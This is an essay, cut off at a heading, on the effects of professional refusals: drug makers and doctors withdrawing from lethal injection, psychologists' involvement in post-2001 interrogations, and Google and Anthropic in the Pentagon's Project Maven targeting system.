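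A refusal to build a backdoor is also harder for the police to get around than a refusal to sell facial recognition. Only Apple can change the iPhone's software, so the police can't ask a rival company to add a backdoor. But any competent company can sell them facial recognition software, so they were hardly affected when three of the world's largest technology companies declined to.

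## Executions after doctors and drug makers refused

American prisons have had more trouble replacing the doctors and drug companies that refuse to help with executions than the police had finding other suppliers of facial recognition. The American Medical Association opposed doctors' participation in executions in 1980, two years before the first lethal injection, and drug companies began cutting off supplies in 2011. States kept executing people, sometimes with untried drugs or staff who couldn't find a vein.

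A lethal injection malfunctions when the prisoner survives or suffers pain that the method should prevent. It is meant to kill the prisoner, and only people who think the state shouldn't do that consider the death a harm.

### How lethal injection works

Oklahoma adopted lethal injection in 1977. Medical associations wouldn't get involved, so legislators turned to the state's chief medical examiner, Jay Chapman. He described himself as an "expert in dead bodies but not an expert in getting them that way", according to Reprieve's *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024), a study by a charity that campaigns against the death penalty. Most states then used the same three drugs for about 30 years:

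1. Sodium thiopental, a barbiturate, makes the prisoner deeply unconscious.
2. Pancuronium bromide paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing.
3. Potassium chloride stops the heart.

If the first drug fails, the prisoner suffocates while awake and then feels an intense burning. The second drug prevents any movement or cry, so the death may look peaceful to witnesses. Many states now use one large dose of pentobarbital, another barbiturate, without the paralysing drug, so a prisoner in pain can at least show it.

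Lethal injection depends on getting a thin tube into a vein. A nurse can usually do this with a healthy patient, but many prisoners are old or ill, or have damaged their veins by injecting drugs. If no vein in the arms or legs is usable, someone has to put a central line into a deeper vein in the chest, neck or groin, which usually takes a doctor. With the three-drug method, someone also needs to check that the prisoner is properly unconscious before the second drug is given. Anaesthetists do this in hospitals, but according to *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009), few if any states had doctors doing it to the standard that prisoners' lawyers wanted.

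### What the American Medical Association forbids

The American Medical Association (AMA) lets its members hold any opinion on the death penalty but forbids them to take part in an execution. It defines taking part broadly, so a doctor may not start the IV line, monitor the prisoner's heart, or supervise or advise the people who inject the drugs. The AMA has even told the Supreme Court that a doctor may not testify about which of two methods would hurt less.

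The AMA can't do much to enforce this. In 2009 only about 20% of American doctors were members, and expulsion doesn't affect a doctor's right to practise. State medical boards can take away a licence, but by then none had ever disciplined a doctor over a lethal injection. When North Carolina's board threatened to, the state's supreme court stopped it. The American Board of Anesthesiology went further in 2010 and announced it would withdraw certification, which many hospitals require, from anaesthetists who took part.

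Many doctors have taken part anyway. One in Georgia inserted a central line when nurses couldn't find a vein, and doctors attended all 11 of California's lethal injections. But the AMA's position has left states with fewer doctors to choose from. *Behind the Curtain*, Konrad's report for the Death Penalty Information Center, describes one doctor who carried out executions after facing at least 20 malpractice suits. Two hospitals had barred him, and he gave prisoners the wrong doses, partly because he was dyslexic and followed no written protocol.

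### How states replaced the drugs

The drug shortage began as an ordinary supply problem. Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, ran short of an ingredient and planned to move production to Italy. Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira couldn't give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental. States switched to pentobarbital, but its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, restricted sales that July, and the European Union tightened its export rules in December. By 2018, Konrad reports, every federally approved supplier of the usual execution drugs had blocked their sale for that purpose. The companies had commercial as well as moral reasons, since few want to be associated with executions.

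Some states tried other drugs. Konrad counts eight that executioners first used after the start of 2011. The most controversial was midazolam, a sedative that doctors often give before surgery. It makes people drowsy and forgetful, but many anaesthetists doubt that it can keep someone unconscious through severe pain. In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowly allowed states to use it.

Other states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and face much lighter regulation than large manufacturers. In 2012 a contaminated steroid from a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed 64 patients. In 2015 Georgia called off an execution at the last moment because its compounded pentobarbital had turned cloudy, with particles floating in it.

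States also hid their suppliers, partly to protect them from campaigners. Thirteen passed new secrecy laws between 2011 and August 2018. Secrecy contributed directly to a mistake in January 2015, when Oklahoma executed Charles Warner with potassium acetate instead of potassium chloride. An official had ordered the drugs by telephone, and the pharmacist never received a written order or a copy of the protocol. The public learned of the error about eight months later, after officials had come within hours of repeating it on another prisoner.

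In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the Supreme Court approved Kentucky's three-drug method of lethal injection. For *Lethal Injection Chaos Post-Baze*, law professor Denno (2014) studied more than 300 court cases from the next five years that cited the decision, and found that states had changed their protocols more often in those years than in the previous three decades. Some had changed them from one execution to the next. Officials often picked a new drug because they could get it, with little outside review.

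Her study measures change but doesn't show how many of the changes hurt prisoners. Cases that reach court also tend to come from the states with the most disputed methods, and many of the changes were attempts to end lawsuits. Several opponents of the death penalty helped pay for the research, including a foundation set up by Arthur Zitrin, a doctor who had tried to get Georgia's medical board to investigate colleagues who took part in executions. Even so, a team that keeps changing its drugs can't learn much from experience, and Parnas thought most software became dependable through experience.

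### Clayton Lockett

Oklahoma planned to execute two men on the evening of 29 April 2014. Clayton Lockett was to die first, and the state would use midazolam for the first time. The team spent 51 minutes trying to place an intravenous line and punctured Lockett 16 times. A doctor placed the line in a vein in his groin, and officials covered the site with a sheet to preserve his dignity.

After the drugs went in, Lockett writhed, clenched his teeth and tried to lift his head. Someone raised the sheet and found a swelling larger than a golf ball. The IV line had failed, and the drugs were collecting in his flesh. Officials closed the curtain and halted the execution, but Lockett died 43 minutes after it began.

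Midazolam became notorious because of Lockett's death, but his death is poor evidence against the drug, because thiopental would have leaked into the flesh too. Florida had a similar failure in 2006, years before the boycott, when executioners pushed a needle through Angel Diaz's vein and injected the old drugs into the tissue around it. Oklahoma's investigators concluded that staff would have noticed the problem with Lockett's IV line sooner if they had been able to see it. They also blamed the stress of planning two executions for one night.

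Arizona's execution of Joseph Wood three months later is much better evidence against the new drugs. Officials reported that the IV lines were in place, but Wood was given 15 doses of midazolam and an opioid, gasped for well over an hour and took almost two hours to die. In 2017, according to Konrad, witnesses reported problems such as gasping, heaving or clenched fists at seven of the 11 executions with midazolam. Some of those movements may be harmless reflexes in an unconscious person, but the drug makers' refusal probably made these executions worse.

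### Tennessee in 2026

Placing IV lines remains a problem even where states have pentobarbital. On 21 May 2026, staff in Tennessee quickly placed one line in Tony Carruthers's arm but couldn't place the backup that the protocol required. The doctor, Mark Fowler, then tried and failed to insert a central line. Fowler had testified the year before that he hadn't placed one since about 2013, when he worked in an emergency room. In NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026), he said that the doctor's only job is to declare the prisoner dead, but the protocol also makes the doctor responsible for the central line. The governor stopped the execution and gave Carruthers a year's reprieve.

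The state's next attempt, on Christa Pike, went even worse. *Witnessing the Failed Execution of Christa Pike* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that her lawyers had warned that small veins and a blood disorder would make an injection painful and likely to fail, and had asked for a hanging instead. On 30 September the team used about ten needles and struggled to push even salt water through the line it ended up with. Pike complained of burning in her arm, received two doses of pentobarbital and kept breathing. She spent several days on a ventilator and later went back to prison. The head of the Death Penalty Information Center told the Associated Press that nobody else had survived execution drugs.

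Pike's lawyers think the drug pooled in her arms without reaching her bloodstream. *Atlanta doctor breaks down Christa Pike's failed Tennessee execution* (Moyer, 2026) reports severe burns, which would fit a leaking line. A weak batch of the drug could also explain why she survived, and a 2022 review found that Tennessee didn't test its drugs properly. The governor has ordered an outside investigation.

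| Prisoner | State and year | Main drug | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel Diaz | Florida, 2006 | Thiopental | The line |
| Clayton Lockett | Oklahoma, 2014 | Midazolam | The line |
| Joseph Wood | Arizona, 2014 | Midazolam | The drug |
| Charles Warner | Oklahoma, 2015 | Midazolam | The secret purchase of another drug |
| Christa Pike | Tennessee, 2026 | Pentobarbital | The line |

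The drug makers' withdrawal can explain Wood's death and Warner's, but not a badly placed IV line, which the doctors' refusal might explain. One of Carruthers's lawyers said in Nashville Banner's *Questions raised about the doctor who was overseeing Tony Carruthers execution* that "most medical professionals do not participate", so states have to "scrape the bottom of the barrel". In a letter to the governor, more than 40 Tennessee doctors and nurses called such failures the predictable result of relying on "unscrupulous actors". The Zurich experiment on immoral work similarly found that the least scrupulous people ended up in the harmful jobs.

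Nobody can test this explanation properly, because doctors refused before lethal injection was first used, so there is no earlier period of willing doctors to compare with. Tennessee also made its own problem worse by dropping a training requirement, which no medical association made it do. Between 2018 and 2022, its execution team had to place a real IV line in a volunteer at monthly rehearsals, but the protocol it adopted in 2025 no longer requires this, according to Nashville Scene.

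### Botched executions before and after the boycott

In the broadest count of botched lethal injections, Reprieve combined four existing lists and checked each case for signs of trouble, such as repeated attempts to place a line, the wrong drug, or a prisoner who spoke after the injection. It left out cases where the evidence was too thin. Of the 1,407 lethal injections that states and the federal government carried out or attempted through the end of 2023, it counted 73 as botched, or 5.2%. The rate was 8% for Black prisoners and 4% for white prisoners, and Reprieve couldn't explain the difference.

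About three fifths of the 73 cases involved trouble with the intravenous line. There were failures with thiopental, pentobarbital and midazolam. Reprieve calls for an immediate halt to lethal injection and led the campaign to persuade drug companies to withdraw, so it has a reason to stress that the old drugs failed too. Cases like Diaz's show that they did.

The study's case descriptions allow a rough comparison of the years before and after the boycott, though the study doesn't make one itself. They cover at least 18 botched injections from 2011 onwards. Konrad's figures imply that states had completed 1,060 injections before 2011, and one more attempt had failed, in Ohio in 2009.

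| Period | Injections carried out or attempted | Botched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2010 | 1,061 | At most 55 | At most 5.2% |
| 2011–2023 | 346 | At least 18 | At least 5.2% |

The later rate is therefore at least as high as the earlier one. It is probably higher, because the count of 18 leaves out Joseph Wood, whom Reprieve almost certainly counted, but the size of any increase is very uncertain. Konrad cites scholars who judged that more than 7% of lethal injections had gone wrong by 2010. That would be at least 74 cases, while Reprieve's count for the same years is at most 55. Changing the definition can therefore move the earlier rate by two percentage points, which might be as large as the boycott's effect.

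Closer attention after 2011 also makes the later years look worse. Reporters and lawyers had learned to watch for gasps, and more prisoners received a single drug that left them able to move. Secrecy has the opposite effect, and 14 of the 17 states that carried out lethal injections between 2011 and August 2018 kept witnesses from seeing at least part of the procedure. Alabama hides the insertion of the intravenous line. Joe Nathan James's execution there in 2022 took more than three hours, and the public learned what had happened to him mainly from a private autopsy.

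Lethal injection had a poor record even before the boycott. According to figures in MLK50, a Memphis news outlet, more than 270 (about 3%) of the 8,776 American executions between 1890 and 2010 went wrong. Injection, which unlike hanging or shooting requires someone to find a vein, caused more problems than other methods.

### Should doctors take part?

The philosophers Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby think doctors should be allowed to take part in executions, and that the record of botched executions is one of the best reasons to allow it. Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011) summarises their argument that executions are legal and will continue, and that a skilled doctor can spare the prisoner needless pain. Nelson and Ashby accept that helping with executions is not what medicine is for, but don't think it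 is wholly opposed to medicine. They would let the AMA expel members who take part, but think it goes too far for a certifying board to threaten a doctor's livelihood.

The argument resembles the case for needle exchange. The crucial difference, according to the psychiatrist James Boehnlein in *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?* (2013), is that a condemned prisoner can't consent to the procedure or refuse it. The doctor is using medical skill for the state's purposes, on someone who isn't a patient and who will die as a result. Boehnlein also cites the view that the rule applies only to doctors acting as doctors, so a doctor could join a firing squad as an ordinary citizen.

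Medical bodies worry about legitimation too. Henry, in *AMA to Supreme Court*, quotes the AMA's warning that people want to believe execution is "somehow scientific—nearly antiseptic", a delusion that "cheapens life and makes its extinction easier". The AMA adds that patients may stop trusting doctors who also kill for the state. Both effects are plausible, but neither would be easy to measure, and lethal injection looked like medicine long before the public knew whether a doctor was in the room. (American psychologists' main professional body made the opposite choice about interrogation, and let its members stay.)

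Boehnlein is right that a prisoner can't consent to an execution, but a prisoner can still want it done competently. In 2022 Frank Atwood guided his Arizona executioners to a vein in his hand because he feared something more invasive. Carruthers's lawyers have asked a court to let only a qualified person place a central line in him. They may hope no such person will agree, but they are also asking for what most people in his position would want.

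A refusal can hurt the prisoner directly. Russell Bucklew, on Missouri's death row, had blood-filled tumours that he feared would burst during an injection, so he asked for lethal gas instead. The law required him to show that gas would be significantly less painful. His own medical expert, the anaesthetist Joel Zivot, refused to compare ways of killing someone because he thought it unethical. In 2019 Bucklew lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, partly because he hadn't shown that gas would hurt less, and Missouri executed him that October. A comparison from Zivot might not have changed the result, but a doctor who describes the risks of two methods contributes far less to a killing than one who injects the drugs. Any complicity is slight, so the AMA's rule seems too strict here.

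### The executions that didn't happen

In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales only if it used a barbiturate alone or had an expert make sure he was unconscious. Records from earlier executions had suggested that some prisoners were still breathing when they received the paralysing drug. The state found two anaesthetists willing to attend. Hours before the execution, they learned that they might have to give more drugs if Morales woke up, and they withdrew. The state then decided to use the barbiturate alone, but the judge required a licensed professional to inject it, and the state couldn't find one before the death warrant expired.

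California hasn't executed anyone since. The two anaesthetists' withdrawal stopped one execution and started a long delay, but it was only part of the reason. Lawsuits over the state's methods went on for years, and Governor Gavin Newsom imposed a moratorium in 2019. In November 2026 he announced plans to commute more than 500 death sentences, though most of the commutations need the approval of the state's supreme court. The withdrawal worked because a judge had required the anaesthetists' skills. Without that order, California would probably have gone ahead without them, as other states did.

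The drug makers stopped executions in more places. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, mainly because it couldn't buy the drugs. After its legislature promised suppliers secrecy in 2023, the state soon obtained pentobarbital, and executions resumed in 2024. Ohio has had none since 2018, and its governor has cited the difficulty of getting drugs. Idaho's prison director said in 2024 that contractors were also unwilling to work on a project related to executions, though the state kept looking (Michigan Public, 2024).

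Other states found methods that need neither drugs nor doctors. In 2022, Alabama tried for more than an hour to place an intravenous line in Kenneth Smith and failed. In 2024 it executed him with nitrogen gas, the first such execution anywhere. UN experts have compared the method to torture. AFP's *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads* (2026) counts 47 executions in 2025, including 39 by injection, five by nitrogen and three by firing squad in South Carolina.

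Executions nationwide fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, before the boycott began. They reached a low of 11 in 2021, during the pandemic, then rose to slightly above the 2010 level in 2025. The figures in *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) imply about 39 executions in 2026 as of one week in November, 20 of them in Florida. In 2014 Denno thought drug shortages might dismantle the death penalty. The shortages delayed many executions, and some prisoners died of natural causes or won their appeals in the meantime, but shortages haven't stopped a state determined to carry out executions.

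The refusals therefore prevented or delayed some executions and made some others more painful. The drug makers' effect is clearer than the doctors', because states can point to the drugs they lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would carry out 100 executions with everyone's help and botch five. If the refusals reduce the total to 90 but raise the failure rate to 8%, about seven executions are botched. Opponents of the death penalty will weigh ten lives saved, or at least prolonged, against two more agonising deaths, while supporters will see no benefit to offset the added suffering.

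Failures might also turn the public against executions. A Gallup poll after the attempt to execute Pike found support for the death penalty at 49%, the lowest since 1971. Support had been 52% a year earlier, and a fall of three points could easily be chance, though the head of Reprieve's American branch said it had "dropped off a cliff". The Tennessee doctors and nurses want the state to find a way to execute people without them, according to News From The States. They haven't asked for abolition. Because they refuse openly, the state can at least look for a way to do without them.

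## Psychologists who stayed to keep interrogation safe

American medical associations told doctors to keep away from executions, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the country's main association of psychologists decided that its members could make interrogation safer by taking part. By then psychologists were already advising military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American base in Cuba. Two others had designed the methods the CIA was using on prisoners in secret jails abroad.

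### The argument for taking part

The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) argued that psychologists could help to keep interrogations "safe, legal, and ethical for all participants". It reasoned that interrogators may go too far because the work is stressful and its rules are often unclear, and that psychologists know how to notice this and ideally correct it.

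Scoop's *How the Pentagon's Inspector General Report Contradicts What the APA Has Said* quotes the association's leaders as saying that psychologists had a critical role in keeping interrogations "safe, legal, ethical and effective". The task force had used those four words only about psychologists' own work. The word "effective" adds a second job, which is to help get results. In the gentle murder puzzle, Smith had a duty to kill gently but no duty to kill efficiently. A psychologist who has promised both safety and results will struggle when an interrogator says that the gentle method isn't working.

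The task force set out twelve rules. Psychologists could not take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and had to report any they saw. They could not use a detainee's medical records to harm him, or act as both his therapist and his interrogators' adviser. But the rules gave them no power to stop an interrogation. They had to report abuse to "appropriate authorities", who might be the same officers who had ordered it. If they couldn't resolve a conflict between the law and professional ethics, they could either refuse on human rights grounds or follow the law. By then, Justice Department lawyers had secretly advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard a prisoner, strapping him down and pouring water over his covered face until he felt he was drowning.

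Six of the nine voting members were on the payroll of the military or the intelligence agencies, according to Common Dreams' *Dismantling the Master's House* (2012), an article by critics of the task force. It adds that the military had given the members its own written description of the job before they met, and that their conclusion nearly copied it. Olson, Soldz and Davis (2008), in *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association*, point out that the association's board accepted the report unusually fast. The members were largely judging their own employers, although a task force on this subject needed people who knew the work.

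### The CIA's two contractors

The CIA gave psychologists far more than an advisory role. It hired James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who had worked at an Air Force SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) school, which prepares American troops for capture by subjecting them to mild versions of what a brutal enemy might do. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), neither man had ever been an interrogator or had specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda.

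They turned the school's methods into a list for use on real prisoners, drawing on the theory of "learned helplessness", which holds that people who can't escape pain stop trying to. They then used the methods on some of the CIA's most important detainees. They also judged whether detainees, including those they were interrogating themselves, were mentally fit for more interrogation, and assessed whether the programme worked. The CIA paid their company $81 million before ending the contract in 2009.

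*Findings, Conclusions and Areas of Dispute* (Bennett and Danzer, 2014) compares the committee's findings with the CIA's answers. The CIA accepted that it should not have let contractors evaluate their own work, and said it had begun to restrict them in 2003. It rejected the charge that they were inexperienced, arguing that their years at the school and one man's research on captivity made them the best people available. The committee's Republican minority did not address the finding.

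The committee also concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get accurate information. Seven of the 39 detainees who went through them produced no intelligence, and several others made things up. The CIA disputes this conclusion, though it agrees that it never properly evaluated the methods. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, wrote in the study's foreword that staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but did not interview CIA officials. The study is therefore better evidence of what happened than of what people were thinking.

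In a 2007 statement quoted in PBS's *How the CIA Outsourced Torture*, the two men said that their work had been legal and ethical and that they opposed torture. Jessen testified at Guantánamo in July 2024 that waterboarding was "a nasty thing" but that he had felt it "had to be done" (Lawdragon, *CIA Psychologist Waterboarded, Comforted, Received Poem from Accused 9/11 Mastermind*, 2024).

### Advisers at Guantánamo

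A psychiatrist, Paul Burney, and a psychologist, John Leso, arrived at Guantánamo in mid-2002 expecting to treat American soldiers, but commanders assigned them to help with interrogations. The Senate Armed Services Committee later described heavy pressure on them to suggest harsher methods. In October they wrote a memo that sorted methods, including long isolation and 20-hour interrogations, into three levels of severity. They warned in the same memo that harsh methods would probably produce false information and that building rapport worked better. Officers sent a similar three-level list to Washington, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of it on 2 December.

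Other military psychologists say they limited abuse. Colonel Larry James, who became the chief psychologist for Guantánamo's intelligence staff in 2003, wrote in a memoir that he stopped abusive sessions and taught young interrogators to build rapport. This is his own account. Colonel Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist who knew the SERE methods well, emailed the advisers in October 2002 to recommend strongly against using physical pressure on detainees. His email survives, but it did not change the policy.

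The best-documented objection came from Michael Gelles, chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS). In the National Security Archive interview *Dr. Michael Gelles*, he recalled watching soldiers in Afghanistan question a man they had left standing, without success. One of Gelles's colleagues sat the man down, removed his restraints, gave him tea and asked about his family. Within about two hours, the man had explained where some rockets were coming from. Gelles admitted that he prefers to tell his success stories, and that some people won't talk to anybody or have nothing to say.

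Gelles thought it was absurd to use SERE methods to get information. A student at a SERE school knows that the instructors won't kill him, and trained staff control how far the treatment goes. A prisoner has no such assurance, and many of the interrogators were about 19 years old. Gelles expected "drift", in which frightened people who have permission to be a little cruel gradually become crueler.

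In November 2002 Gelles and an FBI agent read a plan for a harsh interrogation at Guantánamo and wrote an alternative, which commanders dismissed. Gelles and a colleague went to the director of NCIS, David Brant, who kept his agents away from the interrogations and took the two men to see Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. Mora was horrified and asked for a fuller alternative, so they wrote 60 or 70 pages with other experts. When they presented it at Guantánamo, the commanding general replied that people who wanted to be on the team had to wear the same jersey.

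In Truthout's *The Ethical Interrogation*, Soldz (2009) credits Mora's protest with forcing at least a temporary change of policy. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval in January 2003. In April he approved a longer list of methods that left out the harshest, such as stress positions, nudity and the use of dogs. By January interrogators had already spent weeks interrogating Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi suspected of having tried to join the September 11 hijackers. The Bush administration official in charge of the military trials later concluded that his treatment met the legal definition of torture. Soldz also argues that the alternative plan for al-Qahtani was itself unethical. If so, even the psychologist whom the association held up as a model had moved some way towards the methods he was resisting.

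### How safety staff became cover

American law defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause severe pain or suffering. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers wrote that an interrogator who honestly believed a method would cause no lasting mental harm lacked that intention, and could show that the belief was honest by consulting experts. A psychologist's opinion that a detainee could stand the treatment therefore protected the interrogator even if the opinion was wrong. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *PENS Annulment Background Statement* argues that the military and the CIA used psychologists to give legal protection to otherwise illegal treatment.

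The lawyers approved ten methods for the CIA's first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, partly because the CIA assured them that a medical expert would be present and that interrogators would stop if medically necessary. But investigators for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that managers regularly overrode medical officers who questioned the methods' safety and psychologists who wanted detainees to have more human contact. In at least two cases, interrogators went ahead after medical staff warned that the methods could make injuries worse.

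Safety limits also showed interrogators how far they could go. In 2005, the Justice Department, advised by CIA medical staff, allowed interrogators to douse a detainee with 5°C water for up to 20 minutes, about two-thirds of the time in which hypothermia might set in. A doctor may have meant the limit as a warning, but it also gave interrogators permission to continue for 19 minutes. Medical care could also help interrogators continue. Staff treated at least one detainee for swelling so that interrogators could keep him standing and awake.

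These limits may still have saved lives. At one CIA prison, untrained officers questioned people without supervision, and in November 2002 a man they had left partly naked and chained to a concrete floor died, probably of hypothermia. Someone with the authority to move him to a warm room could have prevented his death. It was malfunction harm, since the CIA wanted him alive and talking, while waterboarding as approved was intended-use harm. Safety staff could reduce malfunction harm, but their approval also made waterboarding easier to authorise. In the earlier drone example, a repair that prevented a tenth of the deaths did more harm than good if it raised use by more than about 11%. If the lawyers would have refused to approve the methods without expert backing, the psychologists raised use by far more than that. Nobody can tell whether the lawyers would have refused, because officials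 badly wanted the methods approved.

Refusing to take part also did harm. The committee found that the FBI and the Defense Department limited their involvement because of the CIA's methods, and this left fewer skilled people to question detainees. The military also declined the CIA's requests to give its detainees medical care, and they had few other places to get it. In 2005 the head of one CIA prison complained that headquarters was sending "problem, underperforming officers" or complete beginners. This is good evidence that refusals can leave an activity to less capable people. But the CIA had not consulted the government's experienced interrogators before it started, and it turned down the FBI director's requests for access, so the refusals explain only part of the shortage of skilled staff.

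### The Hoffman report and its critics

In November 2014 the American Psychological Association (APA) ordered an outside investigation of its dealings with the government. David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, led it. The *Independent Review Report* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) concluded that senior APA officials had colluded with the Pentagon over the 2005 rules and that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists. Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, quotes the finding that the APA and the Pentagon had wanted "loose, high-level ethical guidelines". According to Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report*, the APA had matched its ethics policy to the Pentagon's guidelines to protect psychologists' involvement.

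If that is right, the rules meant to restrain the Pentagon's psychologists added little to what the Pentagon had already accepted. Hoffman thought the APA's main motive was to win favour with the Pentagon, a large employer of psychologists. He found no evidence that APA officials had known about the CIA's programme.

Psychologists named in the report reject it. Banks asked whether it was too much like a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury" and said he had been working against abuse, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*. Banks, James and another retired colonel, Debra Dunivin, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation in 2017. Banks, Dunivin and James (2024) argue in *En Banc Consolidated Reply Brief of Appellants* that Hoffman had documents contradicting the main conclusion. They have pointed to military rules that already banned abusive treatment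 by 2005, which would make the APA's reliance on those rules look much less suspicious.

The case has mostly been about procedure. In November 2025, the D.C. Court of Appeals upheld a local law that lets judges dismiss weak lawsuits over public debate early, and sent the psychologists' other arguments back to a smaller panel (*Banks v. Hoffman*, 2025). It did not decide whether the report was accurate. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) has since supported the defendants' request for a rehearing, so the panel presumably ruled at least partly for the psychologists.

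The dispute is largely about motives and what particular people did. Whatever its outcome, the 2005 rules were weak as written. They gave psychologists no power to stop an interrogation and no guaranteed way to report abuse to an outsider.

### Doctors, psychiatrists and the ban of 2015

In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogating detainees, which ruled out being in the room or advising on methods for a particular person. The American Medical Association adopted a similar rule the same year. It also forbade doctors to monitor interrogations in order to intervene, the job that the psychologists' task force had recommended. Both bodies allowed some general training, since a doctor who teaches interrogators to recognise mental illness isn't approving what they do to anyone.

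The Pentagon responded that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists as advisers. As with facial recognition, one group's refusal had little effect because another group was willing. The medical rules didn't keep all doctors out of the CIA's prisons either, though the CIA's worst abuses came before 2006.

The APA changed its policy after Hoffman reported. Psychiatric News quotes Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologising for "not listening to the critics". In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, but still let them advise on general policy for humane treatment. The military then withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo.

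The ban also harmed detainees by restricting military psychologists from treating them at Guantánamo. In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the APA to reconsider, but the APA's council later voted down a proposal to allow such treatment. Supporters of the ban replied that a prisoner could hardly trust a therapist who worked for his jailers. That objection is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to leave a prisoner who wants treatment with fewer people to ask. By 2015 the CIA's programme was long over, so we can't tell from the ban whether a united refusal in 2002 would have stopped it.

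### What an inside role would need

Gelles had no more power to stop an interrogation than Burney and Leso did, but his boss worked outside Guantánamo and was willing to take the matter to the Navy's top lawyer. Someone in a safety role needs that independence, with pay and promotion that don't depend on the people running the interrogations. Mitchell and Jessen could end a session when they thought a detainee had had enough, but they lacked independence because they were also conducting the session and earning money from the programme.

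An independent expert also needs the authority to halt a session immediately. Anyone who restarts it should have to give written reasons. CIA supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing, which left no record for investigators.

Reports should go automatically to people whom the programme can't punish or withhold information from. The CIA didn't tell its own inspector general about the programme until a detainee had died, by which time it had held at least 22 people. It restricted what most members of the Senate committee could learn until 117 of its 119 known detainees were in custody. A psychologist sworn to secrecy can't go to the newspapers as Parnas did, so an inspector general, Congress and the Red Cross need guaranteed access. The committee's account of how the programme ended supports this. Press leaks, court rulings and other countries' refusal to host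 the prisons did far more to end it than objections from CIA staff.

A psychologist in this role should decide before starting what would make them leave, because drift affects safety staff as well as interrogators. They might choose to leave after a second overruled warning, or at the first request to treat an injury so that a session can continue. They might also give this list to someone outside the programme. When they leave, they should withdraw any earlier approval in writing, because lawyers can otherwise keep citing it.

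An expert with all these powers would also make a programme look more respectable than a powerless adviser could. That may be worth accepting for lawful questioning, where most of the harm comes from interrogators who go too far and a good monitor can stop them. But if the plan is to waterboard someone, a monitor who follows it can't prevent the main harm.

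## Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon's targeting system

The psychologists who stayed with the interrogators had almost no power to stop them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to stay in a different military programme while keeping a contractual ban on two uses of its model, Claude. Claude was running inside Maven, a system the Pentagon uses to find and choose targets. The Pentagon wouldn't accept the ban and removed the company. Google had left a much smaller version of Maven after its staff protested in 2018. Maven kept working after losing each supplier.

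### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Workers labelled objects in many thousands of images, and engineers used the labelled images to train a program to recognise 38 kinds of object. The program then drew boxes around vehicles, people and buildings in new footage, so an analyst knew where to look. The tracker on the imaginary drone does much the same job.

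Google joined as a subcontractor that September, and the news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018. Google said the program only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. They were objecting to intended-use harm rather than to mistakes by the software, because they thought software that recognised people and vehicles well would help the military to watch and kill people.

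In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months' notice. It also published principles that ruled out building weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, later told staff that another contractor would take over and might use Google's ordinary cloud service. *Business Insider* reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the army and the intelligence agencies, had taken over the work. Amazon and Microsoft had Maven subcontracts too.

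Google's refusal never looked likely to stop Maven, so q in the earlier formula was close to zero. It is harder to judge whether the refusal made Maven worse. In 2018 *Wired* reported a lawsuit in which a former employee of Clarifai, a small AI company also working on Maven, alleged that someone in Russia had broken into the company's systems. Clarifai said that an automated program had infected one research server but had not reached any data. The infection happened in November 2017, when Google was still on the project, so Google's withdrawal did not cause it, though it is the kind of weakness one might fear from a less experienced supplier.

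Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in an American army corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. It is unclear whether Maven would have done better with Google's engineers, because nobody has tested Google's software on the same pictures. Snow is also difficult for any program that learned mostly from desert footage.

The protest may have had some influence on the Pentagon's rules for military AI. Afterward, an advisory board began work on ethical principles, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. They called for AI that was reliable, traceable and under human control. Google's own ban lasted until 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic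 and Elon Musk's xAI.

### How Claude came to be in Maven

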